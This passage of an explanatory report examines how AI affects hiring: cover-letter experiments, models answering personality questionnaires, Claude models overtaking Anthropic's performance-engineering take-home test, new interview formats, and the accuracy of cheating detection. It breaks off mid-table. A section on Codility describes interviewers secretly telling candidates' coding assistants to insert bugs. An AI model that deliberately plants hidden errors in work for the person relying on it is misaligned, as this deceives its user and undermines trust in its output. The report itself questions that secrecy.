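ChatGPT raised the letters' quality by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and again the weaker applicants gained most. It didn't raise anyone's chance of an interview, because recruiters cared mainly about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions but not the passages on motivation, even though students repeatedly asked for help with those. It removed 39% of the grammatical errors but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer overall. The students used GPT-3.5, and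 a current model would surely write a more convincing passage on motivation. But unless a student told it why she wanted to work at Philips, it would have to make up a reason.

In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters did no better than chance at guessing which letters had involved AI. When the researchers told them which ones had, they rated the best letters written without AI more highly. Recruiters seem to value a good letter more when they know it was written without AI, but they can rarely tell whether it was.

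Research by Karen Modesta Olsen at the Norwegian business school NHH found that many employers no longer trust cover letters for choosing candidates (Kragh, 2026, *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications*). *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that when an AI grades the letters, the result can depend on which AI wrote them, regardless of the candidate's quality.

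### When AI help makes screening more accurate

Cheaper writing doesn't always hide ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, point out that it depends on whom the AI helps most. In their model, the quality of an application is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. Everyone ends up making the same effort, so the share of the differences in expertise that an employer can infer from the application is

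(E + C)² / (E × (E + B + 2C + L))

where E, B and L are the variances of expertise, boost and luck, and C is the covariance between expertise and boost. C is positive if experts gain more from AI, and negative if novices do.

If E and L are both 1 and there is no AI, B and C are zero and the employer can infer 50% of the differences in expertise. With an AI whose boost also has a variance of 1 (B = 1), that share falls to 33% if the boost is unrelated to expertise (C = 0) and to 12.5% if novices gain more (C = −0.5). If experts gain more (C = +0.5), it rises to 56%, so applications reveal more than they did before AI.

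Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. In the hiring part, people with experience in either data science or management consulting applied for jobs in both fields, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators who had hired in the field estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in it. A parallel part of the study used entrepreneurs and investors. Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made evaluators more willing to pay for outside checks.

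The evaluators became more accurate when judging writers from countries where English isn't the main language. The researchers suggest that experts who struggle with English still know the terms of their trade, so they can steer ChatGPT better than novices. The experiment is three years old, and the evaluators knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, while employers usually don't. Experts may also lose some of their advantage over novices as models need less steering.

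Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model hiring when some applicants are much better than others at polishing their material, a skill unrelated to the job. In their model, the benefit of asking for letters or take-home tests shrinks towards zero as those differences grow. Once the differences are large, doubling them roughly halves the benefit. The best policy then comes close to hiring on credentials and work history alone.

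One proposal gives applicants two routes to a job. Those with strong credentials are hired without submitting anything extra, and some of those who would otherwise miss out can qualify through a demanding letter or test. This spares many applicants pointless work, because an employer who demands polished material from everyone may hire almost the same people.

The assumption that polishing is unrelated to the job fits surgeons, Qian and Yu's own example, better than it fits the bank's analysts. If the analysts will use an AI assistant every day, an applicant who gets good work out of one has shown a relevant skill. Hiring on credentials would also exclude people who are good at the work but have little to put on a CV. A take-home test can help an employer find them.

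### Language models on a hiring questionnaire

Many large companies also make applicants fill in a standard questionnaire. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a questionnaire for software engineers that tests personality rather than skill. Applicants rate statements such as "I keep the promises I make" from 1 to 9. Fu and Shi compared the models' ratings with reference answers that reflected what the company wanted.

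They concluded that all 12 models failed. Eleven typically missed the reference answers by more than two points, and DeepSeek-R1 missed by about 1.6. Correlations with the reference answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.78, and most were below 0.5.

The models erred mainly by giving scores that were too high. The company wanted high scores for keeping promises and meeting deadlines, but only a 3 for "I long for success" and for being ready to make important decisions at any time. Most of the models' answers described an ideal worker who is good at everything, while the company apparently preferred a reliable one without too much ambition. The models' answers were also very similar, so applicants who copied them would look alike.

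Nine AI models did no better when used as recruiters. None rejected any candidate, and seven gave only a recommendation "with reservations" to the candidate whose answers were the company's own reference answers.

This should give employers little comfort. Fu and Shi tested one questionnaire and ran each model on it once. The models could reason but lacked information about what this company wanted, which an honest, capable applicant might also lack. That information is also easy to supply, since Fu and Shi's paper includes the questions and reference answers, which an applicant can now paste into a chatbot.

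### Anthropic's take-home test

Tests of skill should be harder to fake, and Anthropic has described in detail how well one of its own worked. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published by Hume in January 2026, explains how he built and rebuilt the company's take-home test for performance engineers, who make software run faster on the chips used for AI. In late 2023, he asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising ones than the company could interview, so he spent two weeks designing a test to sort them.

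The test uses an imaginary chip, simulated by an ordinary computer program. Like a real AI chip, it can carry out several instructions at once, apply one instruction to many numbers and divide work between several cores. Candidates receive a program that gives the right result but does everything one step at a time, and they rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip. The program follows many paths through a branching tree of decisions, and candidates don't need to know about AI to work on it. The starting program took 147,734 cycles, according to the released test's documentation on Mintlify.

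Candidates had four hours to work at home with their own tools. Anthropic normally asks people to do take-home tests without AI, but it allowed AI here because engineers use it at work and Hume thought a long problem would still require skill. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Several of the best came straight from university with little on their CVs. Hume gives no figures on how well scores predicted later performance.

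By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then scored higher than almost every candidate had in four hours.

The test still helped to identify the best candidates. Suppose 100 people working without AI would each get a different score from 1 to 100, and the AI alone scores 60. Everyone who would score less can hand in the AI's answer, so 60 people tie on 60 and the employer can rank only the top 40. As the AI improves, more people tie, and when it scores 95 the employer can rank only the top five.

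Hume used Claude Opus 4 to find out where it began to struggle, and made that the starting point of a second version. The new starting program ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the old one. He removed the part about dividing work between cores, which Claude had solved, and added features that left more room for clever ideas. He also cut the time from four hours to two because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

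The second version of the test lasted several months. Then Hume watched a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reach the passing mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory was too slow for further gains. When Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best score any human had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

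| Who or what, on the second version | Time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | – | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | About 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Best human, with AI | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in a test setup that gives the model more computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same setup | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
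| Claude Opus 4.5, same setup | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved setup | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Best human | Unlimited | Fewer than 1,363, exact figure undisclosed |

With no time limit, the best human result was still "substantially better" than any of Claude's, according to the notes Anthropic released with the test. But few applicants will spend weeks on a test, and an employer can't fairly compare those who do with the rest.

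### Why Anthropic didn't ban AI

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume mentions that a ban would be hard to enforce, which matters because, in the example of the 100 candidates, an honest person who scores 50 would lose to someone who breaks the rule and submits the AI's 60. He also objected on principle. People at Anthropic still did important work with AI available, so he thought they should have some way to stand out on a test that allowed it.

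Others suggested passing only candidates who did clearly better than Claude did on its own. Hume doubted that this would work in a two-hour test. Candidates usually spent the first hour understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be so far ahead that they would be trying to follow what it had already done. Their best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch. Hume could have tested what Anthropic's engineers now mostly do, such as tracking down difficult faults, designing systems and checking that they work correctly, but that work is hard to score objectively without a lot of time or shared background.

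### From a realistic test to a strange one

Hume based his first idea for a replacement on one of the harder problems he had solved at Anthropic, rearranging a table of data on a chip without causing delays in its memory. With Claude's help, he turned it into a test in less than a day. Claude Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of, so he changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then seemed stuck, but when Hume checked by letting it think for longer, it solved the problem.

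In hindsight, Hume thought the problem was too familiar. Engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with it, and Claude had learned from what they wrote, so it didn't have to work out a solution from first principles as Hume had. Realistic tests tend to have this weakness, because a problem that comes up in one real job has usually come up in many others.

He therefore gave up realism and made the third version a set of puzzles inspired by the games of Zachtronics, a studio known for making players program odd, tiny machines. Candidates have only a few kinds of instruction and must solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. The test deliberately provides no tools for seeing what a program is doing, so candidates must decide whether to build some, and may ask an AI to build them. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people who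 knew the problem less well than he did could beat the model.

Hume reported that early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. He regretted losing the realism of the original test, which he wrote had worked because it resembled real work. He wrote that the replacement "works because it simulates novel work".

That was the position in January 2026. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it doesn't appear to have published their results on the puzzles or said whether it still uses the puzzles. The best models may now be able to solve them. The retired test is now a public competition with a leaderboard, which Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes.

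### What makes a task hard to delegate

Length protected Anthropic's test against AI at first, and unfamiliarity was meant to protect it later. Both protections weaken over time. A four-hour problem that was long for the models of early 2024 was short for those of mid-2025. Unfamiliarity stops helping once people discuss the puzzle online, or once models get better at reasoning about things they haven't seen.

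The original version lasted a little over a year before most candidates would have done better by giving it to an AI model. The second lasted several months, and the first attempt at a third failed before any candidate saw it. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but Hume's method helps explain why the tests didn't last. He looked for tasks just beyond the current model's ability, which are the ones a slightly better model is most likely to solve. A harder task would last longer, but he worried that no human could finish it in two hours.

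Outside hiring, AI also soon solved a newly invented test. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a ten-room text adventure he invented to test language models. He first wrote about it in April 2026 and was still testing models on it in July, before Opus 5 solved it.

Applications and tests are also harder to complete with AI when the AI lacks information it needs. ChatGPT couldn't write the Dutch students' motivation for them, and the models lacked information about what the software company wanted. A better model doesn't automatically overcome this, because it can't use a fact that nobody has given it. But a fair take-home test usually supplies the missing information. To treat outsiders equally, the employer puts everything they need into one folder, which a candidate can give to an AI.

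If the bank wants to keep its weekend test, in which candidates read an insurer's accounts and write a memo, it could follow Hume and invent a type of insurance with rules that appear nowhere else. Candidates would have to reason from the rules, but the bank would learn less about whether they understand real insurers. It could also leave out a document that a good analyst would request and see who asks for it, though this would stop working once candidates learned to ask their AI what was missing.

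Before sending out any version of the test, the bank should have a current model take it several times, with as much thinking time as the model allows. Hume nearly adopted a test that Claude could solve because he hadn't given it enough thinking time at first. The bank would have to repeat this check whenever a better model came out, and would need someone who could write a new test if the old one stopped working. Anthropic had an expert who could do that and early access to the models. A bank that hires six analysts a year might find it cheaper to keep the ordinary test, let candidates use AI, and spend half an hour asking each of them about the memo.

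## Interview formats meant to show a candidate's own reasoning

Before asking a candidate about her memo, the bank has to decide whether to measure her reasoning without AI or her judgement in using it. Employers often confuse these aims. Suppose one candidate reads accounts well but approves whatever an AI assistant drafts, while another reads them more slowly but checks every figure that matters. The first has an advantage in an interview without AI, and the second in one that allows it. A bank that picks the wrong format may therefore hire the wrong person, however well it runs the interview.

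Shibu (2026), in *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, quotes Emily Cohen of the AI coding startup Cognition, who compared banning AI in interviews to "asking a kid to take a math test without a calculator". But schools set such tests to find out whether pupils can do arithmetic, and an employer has a similar reason to ban AI if its staff need the underlying skill to check an AI assistant's work. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34% of hiring leaders said they didn't allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, treats that figure as a rough sign of how divided employers are, and argues that those who expect engineers to use AI at work should test how well candidates use it.

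Employers use six main formats, often in combination.

| Format | Can the candidate use AI? | What the interviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Live problem without AI | No | How she starts, gets stuck and recovers |
| Interview in person | The employer decides | That no hidden screen is supplying the answers |
| Take-home test, then a discussion | Often at home, rarely in the discussion | Whether she can explain and change what she handed in |
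| New facts partway through an answer | The employer decides | Whether she knows which conclusions depend on which facts |
| Review of flawed AI output | The employer decides | Whether she finds the faults |
| Open use of AI under observation | Yes | What she asks for, accepts and rejects |

### Solving a problem live without AI

The trading firm Jane Street still relies mostly on live interviews in which candidates solve problems without AI, although most of its engineers use AI every day. A candidate works through a programming problem with one or two interviewers, talking as she works. They can see how she tries a simple case, discovers that her approach fails and figures out why, steps that a correct finished program would not show.

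In November 2026, Jane Street's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* announced additional interview rounds, which the firm had begun trying that summer with university candidates who visited its offices. In these rounds, candidates write less code and spend more time designing software, checking the quality and purpose of existing code, and producing code with a language model. Not every visit includes these rounds, and the firm tells candidates beforehand what to expect. It doesn't require much experience with AI because it is mainly looking for a feel for good software, which it thinks it can judge without a language model. Testing that feel and the use of AI in separate rounds makes it easier to tell which ability a candidate lacks.

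Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, made a bigger change in October 2026 when he stopped giving candidates coding interviews. He has led engineering on products including the Claude Code desktop app, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews* (2026). In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) writes that small coding challenges used to be "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. Claude is now better at them than people are, and he finds that his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

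Rieseberg objects to the coding interview because he thinks the skill it tests has stopped mattering, not because candidates cheat. If he's right, a stricter version of the same interview wouldn't help. But he sees only the people Anthropic hired, many of whom presumably passed a coding interview, so he can't know how those who failed would have done. His decision also covers only his own teams, not, for example, the performance engineers who took Hume's take-home test.

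Jane Street and Rieseberg could both be right about their own hiring. Rieseberg values engineers who pick an ambitious goal and build a working prototype over a weekend, and a short coding puzzle barely tests for that. Jane Street also wants to see how people organise their work and communicate, which an interviewer can learn from a problem AI could solve in seconds.

### Remote interviews and meeting in person

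A ban on AI is hard to enforce in video interviews. Candidates can buy software that displays AI-generated answers over their screen but keeps them hidden when the screen is shared, according to SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time*. When a candidate seems to be thinking and then gives a good answer, the interviewer can't tell whether the reasoning was the candidate's own.

Interviewers have looked for signs of cheating in how candidates behave. In Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI cofounder calls out cheating interviewee* (2024), one interviewer describes candidates who mispronounced words as they read from the screen, and another describes a candidate who stalled and typed questions in front of a panel of about seven people. Candidates with better tools are harder to notice than these. The interview company Fabric reported signs of cheating in 38.5% of nearly 20,000 interviews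 between July 2025 and January 2026, but these are not confirmed cases.

Meeting in person removes most of this uncertainty, because a candidate across the table can't read from a hidden window. In 2025, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported that fake candidates were swamping a company that hired remotely, and asked whether in-person interviews might return. Even in person, a candidate may still have rehearsed the likely questions with a chatbot, much as earlier candidates did with books, so the interviewer still needs questions that she couldn't have prepared for.

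In-person interviews also require candidates to travel and take time off work, which is hardest on people who live far away, care for someone or have a disability that makes travel difficult. The bank could hold early rounds by video and meet only finalists in person. If it has branches, it could also let candidates take a video interview at the nearest one, on the bank's computer.

### Explaining the work and changing it

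Asking candidates to explain their work can reveal that they don't understand it, even when they were free to use AI. In WashU's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an interviewer recalls asking a candidate what the first line of his solution did. The solution worked, but he admitted that he had no idea. About 20% of the candidates at that company couldn't explain how their solutions worked.

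A take-home test followed by a discussion applies the same idea to a larger piece of work. In *LeetCode Isn't the Job*, mo-arvan describes how a healthcare lab used one to hire two research assistants. Candidates had 24 hours to predict which patients would return to hospital, and they could use AI. The data contained deliberate traps, such as measurements taken after a patient had gone home. A prediction that used these measurements would look accurate in the test but be useless in a hospital, where doctors need the prediction before the patient leaves.

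Of 73 eligible candidates, 45 passed a filter for referrals, 35 submitted work and 14 got a live interview. The lab used the interviews to narrow the field to four. Each of the 14 had 30 minutes to walk through the code, explain a decision, make a small change and fix a fault. Several had submitted polished work but struggled to change it or justify a choice. The final four differed mainly in judgement, including whether they had considered the misplaced measurements without being prompted. mo-arvan recommends telling candidates about the discussion in advance, which is fairer and gives them a reason to understand what they submit.

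The World Bank's Development Impact department is trying written evidence instead. In the bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*, Visintini, Jones and Singh describe running AI tools on an old take-home test for research assistants. Copilot, which couldn't run its own code, scored 55.5% in R and 48.9% in Stata, both statistical languages, which was about as well as the median applicant. Claude Code, which could run and correct its code, scored 80% in R and 81% in Stata. AI lost marks for skipping steps that the task didn't strictly require but a careful researcher would take, such as looking for outliers.

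In its next round, the department plans to collect candidates' AI chats along with their code and grade how they used and corrected the tools. The chats could show judgement that isn't visible in the finished code, and collecting them takes less staff time to arrange than interviews. But a chat is easier to stage than an interview, because a candidate could get her answer from one chatbot and then have a more thoughtful-looking exchange with another for the graders.

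An interviewer can also change the facts while the candidate is answering. One interviewer quoted by Fortune had a candidate who did well on the first coding question, then couldn't produce any sensible code when asked to reorganise the program. The best changes affect only some of the candidate's conclusions, because a candidate who knows why she reached each one can tell which to revise. The method works well against prepared answers but less well against live help, since an AI that can hear the interviewer will adjust to the new fact within seconds.

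These discussions add to a hiring process that candidates already find long. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) reports a survey of 911 software engineers and managers, who remembered interviews becoming longer and more burdensome since 2005. They were volunteers recalling up to two decades, so their answers are better evidence of how the process feels than of how it changed. Romaniuk proposes a short test based on tasks the new employee would soon face, with normal tools allowed, that ends once the employer has enough evidence to decide. If the bank adds a discussion of the memo, it could drop another round.

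### Watching candidates use AI

The design-software company Canva expects engineering candidates to use AI in interviews. When Canva tested its old computer-science questions on AI tools, the tools solved them in seconds, according to Newton in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Canva therefore wrote vaguer and more realistic problems. A candidate might have to build a control system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport, rather than program Conway's Game of Life, a standard exercise with fixed rules. She has to decide what the airport system should do before she can sensibly ask an AI assistant to build it.

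Successful candidates in Canva's trial asked questions about the requirements, gave the AI well-defined parts of the work and improved what it produced. Candidates with little experience of AI often struggled, and Newton attributes this to poor judgement about how to guide it and when to doubt it. Some may only have lacked practice with the tools, which they could get in their first weeks on the job. Canva tells candidates in advance that the interview will involve AI and advises them to practise.

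Meta told employees that it would let some candidates use an AI assistant in coding interviews, according to 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*. A spokesperson confirmed the test in TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*. The pilot began in late 2025. Google planned its own for the second half of 2026, starting with junior and mid-level jobs on some teams in the United States. Shibu describes a round in which candidates find faults in existing code and improve its performance with help from Google's assistant, Gemini. Google also planned to replace one traditional technical interview for junior candidates with open-ended engineering problems, and to expand another round to include a discussion of design decisions from a candidate's past work.

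Interviews that allow AI can still differ in what they grade. Google's interviewers were to assess "AI fluency", which includes writing prompts, checking output and finding faults. According to Hello Interview's preparation guide, *Meta AI-Enabled Coding*, Meta tells candidates that it is testing ordinary coding skills and not their prompts, and some candidates barely use the assistant. A candidate who solved everything without AI could therefore do well at Meta but give Google's interviewers little evidence of AI fluency.

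Some candidates may also have better AI tools than others. GitLab, which makes software for developers, addressed this in an April 2026 proposal, *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*. Every candidate would use the company's own assistant, so nobody would gain from paying for a better one. In one session, candidates would think aloud while designing a program with the assistant. In another, they would use it to add a feature to unfamiliar code. The proposal rules out deliberate time pressure because GitLab wants to see how people think, not how they cope with stress.

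Codility, which sells coding tests, lets an interviewer watch each prompt and reply as it happens. Its reports also quote candidates' prompts as evidence of five AI skills, though this evidence doesn't change the score. In an example from Codility's *AI coding assessments with the real Claude Code and Codex*, a candidate stops the assistant with "wait. that breaks fixed-only orders", which is good evidence that she was checking its work. But a candidate who reads the code and corrects it by hand without comment leaves no such quote, and candidates may learn to type doubts just so the report will quote them. An interviewer who notices a silent correction can ask about it.

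### Assistants that make mistakes on purpose

Watching a candidate use a reliable AI assistant reveals little about whether she would catch its errors, so some employers give candidates AI output that contains errors. Built In's *Is Anthropic’s ‘Cheating’ Scandal the End of the Coding Interview?* describes a test in which the candidate receives AI-written code that loads a whole file into memory at once. The code works on small files and crashes on very large ones, so a good candidate asks how large the files will be.

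A candidate who can use AI may get a second assistant to find the fault for her. GitLab used to have candidates review flawed code, but it estimated in its proposal that AI assistants can now find 90 to 99% of common problems. Codility instead writes tasks that mislead the assistant. In one, candidates repair a meeting planner, and the assistant's first answer is often wrong, according to Codility's *Your engineers use AI every day. Your assessment should too*. Such a task could stop working once a better model gets the answer right.

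Interviewers on Codility's platform can avoid that problem by telling the coding assistant to make a mistake. According to Codility's *AI Instructions for VSCode in Interview*, the interviewer types instructions into a tab that the candidate can't see, and the software passes them to the assistant. Interviewers can also use the feature to supply harmless context, such as a company's coding rules. The feature already worked with Claude Code and Codility's own AI Copilot when Codility extended it to OpenAI's Codex on 19 October 2026. Codility's *Latest from the lab* (2026) suggests having Claude Code or Codex "slip in a bug" to see which candidates review the code.

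Candidates don't see these instructions during the interview or in the review afterwards. There is a case for some secrecy, because an AI assistant's mistakes come without warning at work, and a candidate who already knows where the fault is can't show whether she would have found it.

Hiding the whole arrangement is harder to justify. A candidate who uses Claude Code every day has learned how far to trust it, so if the employer secretly gives her a less reliable version, she may check its work less than she would if she knew. Someone who read about the feature online would check every line. If she fails, she won't learn that the employer caused the error, so she can't object that it was unfair or impossible to find in the time. In Codility's survey, 90% of candidates said they had clear instructions on using AI, but instructions that allow AI don't necessarily tell candidates that it may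 be sabotaged.

Candidates can also be hard to compare. If the interviewer asks the assistant only for "a bug", it may give one candidate a misspelt name and another a subtle error in a date calculation. The instructions also aren't saved with the task, so someone has to re-enter them each time it is reused. An employer would do better to specify one fault, check that a competent person can find it in the time allowed, and use it for every candidate.

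The employer could also tell all candidates beforehand that the assistant may make mistakes, some of them deliberate, and explain the fault after the interview. Candidates might then check more carefully than usual, so the test would measure whether they can find errors more than whether they usually look for them. The employer could still compare candidates, and none would have an advantage from having heard about the trick.

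### Three questions about a finance memo

Codility began selling AI tests for business roles in July 2026, according to its *See who can actually work with AI* (2026), but a bank can test an analyst's reasoning with a memo and a conversation. Suppose a chain of garden centres wants to borrow $3 million to open three shops. It generated $1.2 million in cash last year, and the repayments would be $800,000 a year. The bank requires cash of at least 1.25 times the repayments, and the chain seems to have 1.5 times.

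However, the chain had just started paying its suppliers after two months instead of one. Those bills come to $300,000 a month, so it kept an extra $300,000 that year, which won't happen again. Without that money it has $900,000, or about 1.13 times the repayments. A good candidate would notice this and recommend lending $2.7 million, which lowers the repayments to $720,000 and just meets the requirement.

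Two candidates send in that memo. One understands the argument, while the other copied it from an AI assistant and remembers the wording. The interviewer asks both three questions, which they answer without AI.

| Question | Someone who understands the memo | Someone reciting it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you leave out the $300,000? | "They only get it once. Last year they paid eleven months of bills, and next year it's twelve again." | "It was a non-recurring working-capital movement, so I normalised the cash flow." |
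| Suppliers now want to be paid after one month again. What changes? | "They'd pay thirteen months of bills in a year. That leaves $600,000, which doesn't cover $720,000, so they'd need savings or a later start to repayments." | "Nothing, because I'd already left out the $300,000." |
| What did you want to know that wasn't in the file? | "How the newest shops are doing. If they still lose money, I wouldn't lend for three more." | "More about market conditions, competition and interest rates." |

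The reciter's first answer is correct, and many good accountants would phrase it that way, so the interviewer should ask for a plainer version before drawing a conclusion. The second question separates the candidates better because the memo's wording suggests the wrong answer. Only someone who understands where the $300,000 came from will see that the chain now has to give it back.

Even that answer needs a follow-up, since a capable person can make the same slip under pressure. The interviewer could ask how many months of bills the chain would pay next year. Someone who understands the accounts will probably correct herself, while someone reciting the memo has nothing to work from. The third question has no single right answer, but asking for information that could change this decision is better evidence of thought than listing risks that would fit any borrower.

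A candidate could also let AI write the memo, study it and answer all three questions well. If the bank allowed AI at home, that would be a good result, because she understands the advice she is giving. But she hasn't shown that she would have noticed the $300,000 herself. The bank would have to test that by giving her a short set of unfamiliar accounts and watching her read them without AI. The bank would also learn much less by asking the three questions over video, because a current AI model could answer them all.

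### When nerves, language or disability look like recitation

Namrata Kamdar, whose company Testlify sells hiring tests, told SHRM that "a genuine high performer can explain their thinking" and that a faker can't. But some people who understand their work can't explain it well in an interview. Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched while coding substantially raised people's stress and lowered their performance. A nervous candidate may go blank when the facts change, or repeat sentences from her memo because she knows they are right. Practice helps, but a survey of 131 people preparing for software interviews found that they rarely practised under realistic conditions. Candidates with friends in the industry probably find realistic practice easier to arrange.

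A candidate speaking a second language may pause to translate, prepare whole sentences, or use formal terms she learned from textbooks. She may also mispronounce words she has only read. One interviewer in 2024 took such mispronunciations as a sign that a candidate was reading from a screen. A second-language speaker might well give the reciter's first answer in the table above and understand it perfectly.

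Interviewers can misread disabilities in similar ways. An autistic candidate may look away from the camera and give rehearsed answers. A deaf candidate's eyes may move across the screen before every reply because she is reading live captions. A person who stammers may choose a familiar phrase because she can say it fluently, and someone with a poor working memory may lose track of a changed figure that she could handle easily on paper.

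The bank can reduce these mistakes by scoring what candidates work out and ignoring how they sound. It could write down beforehand what a good answer to each question must contain, such as the thirteenth month of bills, and accept it as a calculation, a sketch or a halting sentence. It could also put each new fact in writing and give everyone a few minutes to think, so that candidates don't have to disclose a disability to get that help. Some will still need other adjustments, and the bank should make it easy to ask for them. Over video, a dishonest candidate can use the extra time to consult an AI. If the interview is held at the bank, with the accounts on paper, the extra time only makes it a few minutes longer.

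## How accurate the detection and the new tests are

An employer that mistakes a stammer or a pause to translate for cheating loses an honest candidate and will probably never find out. How often this happens depends on how many candidates secretly use AI and how well recruiters and software can tell them from honest ones.

### How common employers say covert AI use is

The best-known British figure comes from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose 290 employer members include Rolls-Royce and Accenture. ISE (2026) reports that 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. This figure includes misconduct other than AI use and counts suspected and confirmed cases equally. The most common forms were unauthorised AI use in interviews and in online assessments. According to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'*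 (2026), 66% of respondents reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview, and 47% reported candidates using it to complete online assessments.

These are shares of employers, not of candidates. If only 1 candidate in 400 cheats, an employer that assesses 1,000 candidates still has a 92% chance of encountering at least one who does, so a figure of 92% is possible even if cheating is rare. How often employers encounter cheating is more informative. Prospects Luminate, a British site on graduate careers, reports that the share of employers that frequently encountered it rose from 7% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. That may reflect more cheating, more suspicion or both.

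In 2025, 30% of employers had no way of detecting or dealing with misconduct. Among the others, the most common measures were guidelines (33%) and time limits on assessments (29%), according to ISE. Time limits do little to stop candidates from using an AI tool that answers in seconds, and may hurt slow, honest candidates more than those who cheat. By 2026, 82% of employers were giving students guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55% a year earlier.

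Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed more than 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries in 2025. Among the American hiring managers, 91% had caught or suspected candidates misrepresenting themselves with AI, according to HR Dive. Fortune (2025) reports that 65% had caught someone using AI deceptively. If both figures cover the same behaviour, about a quarter of the managers had suspected someone but never caught anyone.

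University admissions provide a better estimate of how many applicants break the rules. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Since 2023, applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. Applicants wrote the essays unsupervised at home, as candidates do in a take-home test, so the figure is a poor guide to live interviews.

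### Signs that recruiters rely on

Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that candidates who use AI in video interviews give themselves away by pausing while the software writes an answer, filling the gap with phrases such as "That's a good question", and then speaking too formally. His agency tends to end the interview when this happens.

Nobody appears to have measured how often these signs correctly identify cheating. Honest people can show them too, and someone skilled at cheating can hide them. If the agency ends the interview on the spot, it can't ask a follow-up question to check whether it was wrong.

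In the Dutch experiment on cover letters, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at spotting AI help. Five admissions officers did better in a study by Isley and colleagues. Each officer rated up to 100 essays on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero classified half of the essays as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would pick out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

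Of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero labeled 67.8% as AI-written, so by that measure about a third of the officers' suspicions were wrong. If half the essays in the study were AI-written, the published figures imply that officers caught about 72% of those and wrongly suspected about 34% of the others. With the same error rates, their suspicions would be wrong more often if fewer essays were AI-written, and about two-thirds of the time if only 20% were.

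Suspicion affects decisions even without a formal accusation. The programme did not screen essays for AI, but applicants in 2023 and 2024 were less likely to get in if they submitted AI-written essays. After adjusting for hundreds of other details in the applications, Isley and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user. Applicants who used AI may also have been weaker in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

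The officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even when the researchers accounted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had really written them. An honest applicant whose style makes a reader suspicious could therefore lose marks without learning why.

### Text detectors

Early detectors were much more likely to mistake human writing for AI text when the writer was using a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Nearly 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector, while the detectors rarely flagged native speakers' writing.

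The best commercial tools now seem much better. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged almost none of them. It was no more likely to flag essays by international applicants or people who had taken an English test than other applicants' essays. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they got similar main results with Pangram, a competitor. The check on old essays measures only how often the detector wrongly flags honest writing, not how much AI-written text it misses. It may miss a lot, since companies usually tune detectors to avoid false accusations.

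An employer can't assume that the detector it picks will do as well. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. They used texts from 2018 to 2022 to measure false accusations, and compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. The table shows five of the detectors.

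| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Same manuscripts after human editing |
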